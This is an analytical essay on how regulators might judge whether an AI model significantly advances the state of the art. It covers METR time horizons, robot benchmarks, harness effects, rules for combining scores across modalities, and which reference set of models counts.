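METR reports a time horizon instead of a percentage, which can saturate. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a curve to the results:

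Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the one behind Epoch's index, but it uses human time instead of estimated difficulty.

With a typical slope of 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

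### The latest horizons and their error ranges

GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the leading models' horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

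The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the true value could be anywhere from about five months of progress below the estimate to ten months above it. A regulator couldn't have determined from this measurement whether Opus 4.6 was months ahead of the trend.

The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 took a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) noted in March that none took over 30 hours. Using reasonable alternative curves also changed the estimates for recent models, lowering the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raising the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

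In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its ability. The results were still consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the measurement with much longer tasks.

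Human times are another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that lengthens every human time by the same factor moves all the horizons together, so it has little effect on comparisons between models.

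However, equal multiples of task length may not be equal advances. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary more freely with the time a task takes humans, and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this affects the history of the trend more than the comparison of today's best models. It is less certain whether week-long tasks follow the same pattern.

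A longer horizon is also weak evidence that a model can do work that is hard to check. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

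When formal measurement is no longer possible, evaluators have to rely on narrower evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a single task, training a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The judgement may well be right, but another evaluator would struggle to repeat it, and a rule with legal consequences would need more than one task.

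### Whether one trend holds outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks. Many have only an overall score available, so METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce that score.

Horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use through a screen or web page were 40 to 100 times shorter and grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, the only physical system in the comparison, doubled about every 20 months.

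None of the trends was clearly slowing, so exponential growth also held outside software. But the levels and rates differed so much that a model's horizon on software can't be substituted for its horizon elsewhere. A doubling in four months would be normal in programming but extraordinary where horizons normally double every 20 months. A margin for action would have to use the trend for the particular kind of action.

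The method fails when a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, as with questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On that trend, its score would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This doesn't mean that it could do 16 hours of human work, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. METR left out benchmarks where length and difficulty were this weakly linked.

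The comparison dates from July 2025, but the same method gives a rough update for computer use. If every task in OSWorld 2.0 had the median length, Opus 4.8's 20.6% would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. Fable 5's 86% on two-minute tasks implies about 16 minutes. Opus 4.6, an older model than either, had a horizon of around 12 hours on software, about 35 times the estimate for Opus 4.8, so the gap between software and computer use seems to have lasted. These estimates are crude, partly because *OSWorld 2.0* found that tasks people consider easy often remain hard for agents.

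Ordinary work may differ from benchmarks as much as one benchmark differs from another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from Epoch's index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect how models rank, since it would shrink every horizon by the same factor. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If so, a large advance on checkable tasks may correspond to a much smaller advance in ordinary work.

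### Company demonstrations of robots

Robot results depend on the robot's body as well as on the model. Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July and showed it controlling both a five-fingered hand and a simple two-fingered gripper. According to the company's results, collected in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the model succeeded in 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts with the gripper. With the five-fingered hand, it succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 40% at closing a ziplock bag and 36% at screwing in a bulb. Showing only the unscrewing would make the model look much more capable.

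Google DeepMind followed this in November with *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is good evidence that the system can do useful work in a real factory, where light, clutter and worn parts can cause problems that are avoided in a laboratory.

The 96% figure is weak evidence of the size of an advance, because no other model was tested on the same robot and parts for comparison. Its precision also depends on the number of attempts. If 96% meant 24 successes in 25 tries, the true rate could easily be as low as 80%. If it meant 960 in 1,000, the true rate would probably be between 95% and 97%. Even at a true rate of 96%, a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on about 40.

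A conventional factory arm that repeats one fixed movement may be more reliable than the humanoid. The humanoid's advantage would be switching between parts or jobs without an engineer reprogramming each movement, so the relevant test is how many new jobs it can take on. Speed also matters, and Google DeepMind said in July that its robots still had to get faster.

Epoch AI's review of robot capabilities in 2026 offers a better way to describe such evidence, with four levels: severe limits in the laboratory, reliable performance in the laboratory, pilot deployment, and production deployment with proven economic value. The Mercedes-Benz work is at most a pilot. If a model is the first to move a type of task up a level, a regulator could treat it as a candidate for a significant advance, even if it succeeds less often than models do in easier demonstrations.

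### Simulated robots and shared trials

Simulation makes fair comparison much easier, because every model can control the same virtual body in the same room. Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. A regulator could run the same test on next year's models to see whether they do better.

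Treating the 100 episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of 51% to 71% for the success rate. But ten tasks are a small sample of what a humanoid might do. If a model always succeeded on six tasks and always failed on four, repeating each task ten times would add almost no information about other tasks, and its success rate on a wider range could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The test also compares language models with one another, so first place doesn't show that Astra beats models built for robots. Simulators also simplify friction, soft materials and slipping objects, which often make real tasks hard.

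Shared trials on real robots compare models fairly in real environments. In *RoboArena*, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, evaluators at seven universities use the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two unnamed models one after the other, and records which did better. These comparisons produce a ranking, as Arena's image votes do. Because evaluators invent their own tasks, a developer can't easily train for the test.

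The drawback is a small sample. The first round had just over 600 comparisons among seven models, or about 30 for each possible pair. If one model won 64% of 30 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from 47% to 81%, so the two might be equally good. Comparisons with the other models narrow the interval somewhat. A text or image ranking can collect thousands of votes in a few days, but robot trials are slower because someone has to reset the objects on the table after each one. A model built only for one company's humanoid also can't take part, because it can't control the arm.

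A shared trial is the most convincing of these ways to show that a model has advanced the state of the art, if the models can run on the same robot. If they can't, a regulator could ask the company to use its own robot to compare its new model with the best earlier model it can obtain. Outsiders would choose the tasks and wouldn't know which model was controlling the robot. Simulation could then show whether the new model keeps its lead across hundreds of variations that would take too long to set up by hand.

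### Whether the model or the system advanced

Every result in this field comes from a model working with other parts. On computers, these include the scaffolding, or harness, which passes the model's commands to the machine. METR chooses a scaffold for each model by testing it on a small set of practice tasks. An agent system holds the top OSWorld-Verified score, 90.2%. Fable 5, a general model working only through the screen, scored 86.0% in a single run. The agent system's four-point lead doesn't show that anyone has trained a better model than Fable 5.

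The software around the model in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets it run typed commands as well as act through the screen, while the main official entries on OSWorld 2.0 typically use only the screen. Any gain over those entries could come from the extra tool. The same Qwen model also controls the agent, plays the user and grades the answers that need a judge, so replacing it would change all three roles at once.

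Even a small technical setting can affect the comparison. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a partial score of 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 20.3%, both with a limit of 150 steps. GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step, but Opus 4.7 used the standard tools. The 26-point gap therefore reflects both the models themselves and how much each could do within the step limit.

Companies often improve a model and its harness together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra alongside a faster harness and reported that the combination completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product. To judge whether Astra is a frontier model, evaluators need to know how much of that speedup came from the model itself.

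Testing the old and new models with both the old and new harnesses would show how much of a gain comes from the model. Suppose the old model scores 50% with the old harness and 60% with the new one, while the new model scores 62% and 75%. The full gain is 25 percentage points, of which the model accounts for 12 if measured with the old harness and 15 if measured with the new one. If the new model beat the old one only with the new harness, the advance would belong to the combination of model and harness.

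The duties that follow should depend on how much of the gain comes from the harness. If most of it does, classifying the model as frontier would misidentify the cause, and another company could get a similar gain by attaching the same harness to an older model. The system may still need careful testing before release, since people can use it to do things that were impossible before. The Partnership's criterion of whether a provider lets a model act in the real world is a reasonable trigger for such testing.

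Improvements in robots are harder to attribute to a single part. Google's earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 system used one model to plan and check the work and another to turn each step into movements. A better result could come from either model, or from a new hand with more sensitive fingers. If the old models can't control the new hand, researchers can't test all four combinations of old and new models with old and new hands. They can only compare one complete robot with another.

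## Combining the modalities into one verdict

A regulator who has tested a model on text, images, audio, video and action needs to combine five results into one verdict. Partnership on AI's definition requires a frontier model to advance capabilities significantly "across modalities". In ordinary English, this suggests more than one modality, though not necessarily all of them. None of Partnership on AI's four considerations for this top type mentions modalities, so they don't clarify the phrase. Partnership on AI does ask about multiple modalities when describing the middle type, but a model of that type only has to handle them, not advance capabilities in them.

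There are at least four possible rules:

- Any modality: the model beats the record by the required margin in at least one.
- Every modality: it beats the record by the margin in all of them.
- Weighted average: its average score beats the best earlier model's average by the margin.
- No loss: it beats the record by the margin in at least one modality and doesn't fall below the record in any other.

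### Three invented models

The scores below are invented. Each modality has its own scale, with the record set at 100. One earlier model holds all five records, and a ten-point lead counts as significant.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio | Video | Action | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Text specialist | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 106 |
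| Video specialist | 80 | 100 | 100 | 190 | 90 | 112 |
| All-rounder | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

The next table shows which models would count as frontier under the average rule, once with equal weights and once with half the weight on text.

| Rule | Text specialist | Video specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any modality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every modality | No | No | Yes |
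| Average, equal weights | No (106) | Yes (112) | Yes (111) |
| Average, half the weight on text | Yes (115) | No (100) | Yes (111) |
| No loss | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the all-rounder qualifies under every rule, and giving text more weight reverses the verdicts on the two specialists. But if the all-rounder led by nine points in every modality instead of 11, it would fail all the rules, even though it would still beat every earlier model in all five. A regulator could reasonably set a lower margin for the average, because chance errors in five separate tests partly cancel out.

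The "any" rule catches every leap, but it produces the most false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant lead by luck, five tests have a 23% chance of showing at least one. Testing understanding and generation separately for images, audio and video would make eight tests and raise the chance to 34%.

The "every" rule has the opposite fault, and a company could easily evade it. A model that greatly advanced the state of the art in text, image, video and action would not count as a frontier model if its developer left out audio.

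The no-loss rule needs no weights, because a gain in one modality can never offset a loss in another. But different companies hold the records in different modalities. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Epoch AI's general index but scored lower on vision than GPT-6 Astra in Google's exam, so it would fail the rule however large its lead in text. Compared only with its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it would show no loss in vision. The rule also needs to allow for chance variation in scores, because a model whose true ability equalled the record in the four other modalities would have only about a one-in-16 chance of matching or beating the record in all four.

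### Why no weights are neutral

A text exam gives a percentage, a video ranking gives a rating based on votes, and a speech test gives an error rate. Suppose one model scores 90% on the text exam and 1,500 in the video ranking, while another scores 60% and 1,540. Their plain averages are 795 and 800, so the second model ranks higher, even though it makes four times as many mistakes on the text exam and voters would prefer its videos only 56% of the time.

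Dividing each score by its spread, as the EU proposal does for its four text benchmarks, puts the scores on a similar scale but doesn't make them equally important. The spread also depends on which models are in the sample. Adding ten poor video generators would widen the spread of video ratings, so each point of a video lead would count for less.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark made of many tasks to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks, replacing some correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on a task closer together but shouldn't change which model is best at it, so a neutral way of combining scores would keep the same overall ranking.

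On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, one model's rank moved by 86% of the length of the table. A model could still move by 45% when at least half of the answers on every task stayed intact. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly agree about which models are better, the largest move was 33%. The researchers searched for these worst cases, so ordinary errors would do less damage. But the more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the ranking was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one measure of instability and 0.77 on another. None of the benchmarks combined text, sound, video and action, and tasks across those modalities probably disagree more than different kinds of text question do.

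Using only each model's rank on each task avoids the problem of units but creates another. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In Zhang and Hardt's version, which applies to at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining ranks can do all of the following:

- prevent any single task from always deciding the result;
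- place one model above another whenever every task does;
- order two models using only how the tasks rank those two, whatever other models exist;
- work for every possible set of rankings.

Of these conditions, common methods break the one about other models. Zhang and Hardt give an example in which three models, P, Q and R, take nine tasks. On four tasks, the order from best to worst is P, Q, R. On three it is Q, R, P, and on two it is R, P, Q. If a model earns a win each time it beats another on a task, P and Q have ten wins each and R has seven. Adding a fourth model that loses to Q on all nine tasks but beats P on three gives Q 19 wins and P 16. Q is now the sole leader, although P still beats Q on six of the nine tasks. If a legal definition used this method, one company's release could change which of two rivals ranked first.

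Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Arrow*, although they found the same kinds of trouble in rankings by accuracy, speed and length of answer. On formal logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote had no winner. They found such cycles in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects.

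But Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real rankings often follow a pattern. In one such pattern, the models can be placed on a single line so that each measure ranks them lower the further they are from its own preferred point. A majority vote then gives a consistent order. The pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues examined, or about 41%.

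Modalities might behave this way if models ranged neatly from text specialists to video specialists, with all-rounders between them. A regulator would have to check whether they do, and recheck after each major release. Even a consistent order would show only which model leads, not by how much, so the regulator couldn't use it to apply a margin.

No calculation can supply the right weights, because choosing them means judging how much an advance in video matters compared with one in text. A regulator could base that judgement on risk, and should announce the weights before seeing a model's results so that nobody can choose them to suit the outcome.

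### Modalities in EU law

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. Point (d) covers the model's input and output modalities, the "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities "for each modality", and specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences.

Neither the Annex nor the Commission's July 2025 guidelines provide these thresholds. The Act also applies the same compute threshold to video generators and chatbots.

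The guidelines use modalities to decide which models are general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess doesn't qualify, however much compute it used. Music and robot movements are not on the list, so a robot controller would normally fall outside the EU's top category no matter how far it advanced the state of the art.

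A pure video generator can be general-purpose under this test, but it is unclear which models it would have to match. It would score nothing on a text exam, whereas a separate threshold for video would compare it with other video models. Point (d) therefore supports the "any" rule but doesn't establish it, because the Commission must also consider a model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

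### The AGI Score

Other researchers have tried to build a single measure that covers several modalities from the start. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains worth ten points each. The domains follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on human ability tests.

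| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Vision and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Visual and cross-modal working memory add another two. The score therefore reflects progress beyond text that the main text indexes largely miss.

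The score from Hendrycks and colleagues is much less suitable for detecting an advance on the state of the art. Generating images and short videos is worth three points in total, and GPT-5 already had two of them. The hypothetical video specialist would gain only one point for making the best videos in the world. GPT-5 also had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solved famous open problems would gain nothing there. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills such as movement and touch, which excludes robots.

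*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that because the domains are fixed in advance, a system can't pass by doing well on a convenient selection of them. It also notes that the score measures how many areas a system covers, not whether it can apply its abilities in new conditions.

The main objection is to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system with 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. Speed alone would earn it nine points, even though it couldn't retain anything new between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the plain average and proposes a measure that accounts for the coherence of the abilities. An extreme alternative would be to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero because it has no points for memory storage, so penalizing weak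 areas this severely has much the same fault as the "every" rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. They recommend publishing a model's whole profile alongside the total. In *CLBench-V* (2026), a test of how well models learn from text and images supplied with a task, none of the six models led on every dataset, which supports this recommendation.

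A regulator could also get different scores from different assessors, because the framework describes tasks and gives examples, but people assess the answers themselves. This is acceptable in research but awkward when a company's duties depend on a few points.

### Gains that carry over between modalities

A company could build an apparent all-rounder by connecting a chatbot to separate image and video generators, without improving any of them. Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, want to reward something deeper, which they call synergy. A model has synergy if what it learns in one task or modality makes it better at another. Their framework, General-Level, sorts models into five levels using more than 700 tasks. In a June 2025 talk with the same title, Fei (2025) explained the scoring:

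- Level 1 is for specialists, which usually do one task.
- Level 2 uses a general model's average score on understanding and generation tasks.
- Level 3 counts only results that beat the best specialist for a task.
- Level 4 takes the harmonic mean of the understanding and generation scores, which rewards balance. Scores of 80 and 20 give 32, compared with a plain average of 50.
- Level 5 requires a general model to beat the best language specialists at language tasks, as a sign that other modalities have improved its language.

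None of the more than 100 models in the study reached Level 5, and few beat specialists at all. Most handled only one modality besides language. Carry-over between modalities was strongest for images and video. Language helped with other modalities, but no other modality clearly improved language. The results date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover today's leading models.

A general model's score depends on the best specialists and not on other general models, so adding a new chatbot can't change the order of two existing ones, as can happen with rankings. The scoring still requires choosing weights, because Fei uses formulas to convert the tasks' different measures to one scale.

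A more serious objection is that General-Level doesn't measure synergy directly. According to the project's page, *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM*, a direct test would compare a model trained jointly on two tasks with versions trained on each task alone, and retraining large models this way is impractical. General-Level instead relies on the assumption that if a general model beats the best specialist, synergy is the reason.

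A general model may beat a specialist simply because it is much larger or because the specialist is out of date. If a general model that had seen a million X-rays beat a specialist trained on 10,000, the extra X-rays would explain the result at least as well as anything the general model learned from music. The result would still be good evidence of an advance on that task, though only weak evidence of what caused it.

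### Requests that need several kinds of output

In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) interpret "multimodal" differently, asking whether a model can combine modalities within one answer. All three work at Meta, which also makes AI models. Their 893 prompts include a request to identify an animal from a video and pronounce its name slowly, and a request for a cookie recipe with an ingredient list and a tutorial video. Human writers supplied grading criteria for each kind of output.

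The five models tested so often returned the wrong kind of output that grading the content would have added little. The main results therefore measure only whether a model produced the right kinds of output. A model that returns only text when a prompt calls for text and video earns 67 out of 100 for that prompt, whether or not the text is correct. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 34.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest, 15.6. Audio was the hardest kind of output for the models to produce.

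These low scores partly reflect which tools each company had connected to its model. When Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for making images, audio and video, the models produced a gradable result for 71% of the requested outputs. As with tests of computer use, a record may therefore be due to added tools rather than a better model.

Grading the content is also difficult. An AI judge using the written criteria agreed with human graders only 70.8% of the time. The index does at least check for outputs that companies tend to overlook. Patel and colleagues found that almost all recent release reports leave out at least one modality, and that none includes results from tests that require a mix of outputs.

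### A leap in one modality only

Suppose a company releases a model that does nothing except copy any voice from one second of speech, when the previous best needed 30 seconds. Only the "any" rule would count it as a frontier model. It fails the "every" rule, its one advance barely raises an average across the modalities, and it would score close to zero as an AGI.

Partnership on AI would put the model in the middle type, because the top type is limited to general-purpose models and the middle type covers output that people can hardly tell from reality. But a provider who took the consideration about more advanced capabilities literally could put it in the top type. The choice would matter most if the provider wanted to publish the weights.

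There is a good case for leaving narrow models out of the frontier category. Testers know which risks to look for, and some of the strictest practices, such as studying severe risks to the labour market, would usually make little sense for these models. But a narrow model can still be extremely dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI able to create a pandemic pathogen, or to run major cyberattacks, could arrive before AGI. A model that designed viruses but couldn't hold a conversation would deserve far more scrutiny than a chatbot that set modest records in five modalities. A threshold for dangerous capability would handle such a model better than any rule for combining scores.

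A general-purpose model that is far ahead in one modality is harder to classify. The General-Level results suggest that the verdict should depend on the modality. If language helps with images and sound but they help little with language, an advance in text is more likely to spread to other modalities than an advance in video. That would justify giving text more weight, though the evidence is indirect and comes from older models.

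If a model had a significant lead in any one modality, a regulator could require its developer to test that ability and its likely misuse, whatever else the model could do. The full set of frontier practices would apply only to general-purpose models with significant leads in at least two modalities. Requiring at least two is close to the ordinary meaning of "across". Of the three invented models, only the all-rounder would face the full set. The voice copier's developer would have to test how well the model fools relatives and bank security systems, and give banks time to change their checks before release.

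## Which state of the art counts, and who measures against it

How far a model advances the state of the art depends on which models it is compared with. Suppose the best released model scores 170 on a capability index, and a company has an unreleased model that scores 190. A rival's new model that scores 182 is 12 points ahead of the state of the art if only released models count, but eight points behind if unreleased models count too. The rival can calculate only the first figure, because the score of 190 is secret.

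### Released models and hidden ones

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discovery while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

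If a third company's model finds the same weaknesses next spring, it may be the first released model known to have this ability, but at least the third overall. The company could not work out where its model ranks, because the statement names no algorithms, models or dates.

The statement is good evidence that private models have done things that no released model is publicly known to have done. It is weak evidence of how far ahead they are in general, because it includes no benchmark scores and no account of how the models and the researchers divided the work. A released model might also have found some of the weaknesses if researchers had put the same effort into using it.

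It makes sense to compare new models only with released ones. A record-breaking model needs extra care mainly because it is unfamiliar, and a secret model doesn't make the next one more familiar to outsiders. If internal models counted, a company could train a very strong model, keep it, and release a slightly weaker one that would not count as advancing the state of the art, even though the public had never seen anything as capable.

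The rules can still apply to secret models even if the reference set leaves them out. The company with the unreleased model in the example knows its own score and the public record, so it can tell before release that its model is 20 points ahead and qualifies. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audits to cover internal use, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. For example, a thief could steal a model that can break widely used cryptography and use it before its launch.

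"Released" also needs a definition. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot unveiled the model 12 days before the date it had set for publishing the weights. The gap was much longer for OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI lists as published in December 2024 and released almost four months later, in April 2025.

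A company can also release only part of what a model can do. OpenAI planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The testers' version and the public version could score very differently on a hacking test. A workable rule would add a model to the reference set on the day the public can first use it, and count only the abilities of the public version.

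### How far open-weight models trail

A narrower reference set would contain only open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its records are the easiest to check, because a tester can rerun a downloaded model years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

Whether the state of the art includes closed models would make a large difference. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. If a significant advance meant ten points, a new model only two points better than the best closed model would typically qualify when compared only with open-weight models.

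To calculate the lag, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the record-holder was not clearly better. They allowed for uncertainty by resampling the benchmark scores and recalculating the index many times. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it beat the older record-holder in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they instead required its estimated score to be higher than the record-holder's, the lag rose from four months to six.

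Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, is a typical hard case. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. The Kimi and Gemini scores are both uncertain by several points, so Kimi may have caught up with Gemini.

The lag also depends on the date and the test. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, counting from the day Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that, although neither model changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete.

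Open-weight models can have longer lags in particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The UK's AI Security Institute found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

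The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a US regulator that ignored Chinese models would be using an open-weight record about three months older than one that included them.

All these estimates compare one group of public models with another, so they can't measure how far ahead secret models are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI points out that leading companies hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

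### One model, two months behind or eight

The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of reference set. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. According to DeepSeek's published results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

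The table compares it with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the evaluation, on some of CAISI's tests. "Held out" means the test's designers have not published the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (maths contest) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
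| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held out | 78% | 44% |

DeepSeek nearly keeps up on the public tests but falls far behind on the others. *How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Heavier training for public benchmarks can't fully explain DeepSeek's results, because it also scored only about 32%, against GPT-5.5's 71%, on a hacking test that CAISI built from challenges on an existing training platform. The model may be weaker at hacking and long programming tasks.

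CAISI combined the results on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks would have hidden most of this gap. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, which makes it harder to accuse the US agency of picking tests that made a Chinese model look bad.

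### The right set for each decision

Open-weight models are the right comparison when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not beat every released model, so it would not be frontier if compared with all of them. But publishing its weights gave everyone abilities that had previously been available only through companies, which can monitor users and cut them off. People can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't recall it.

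Regulators could therefore compare a model with all released models when deciding how much testing it needs, and with open-weight models when deciding whether to restrict publication of its weights. Partnership on AI, whose strictest advice concerns open release, could remove much of the doubt about what "current state of the art" means by naming both comparison sets.

### Before training, before release and afterwards

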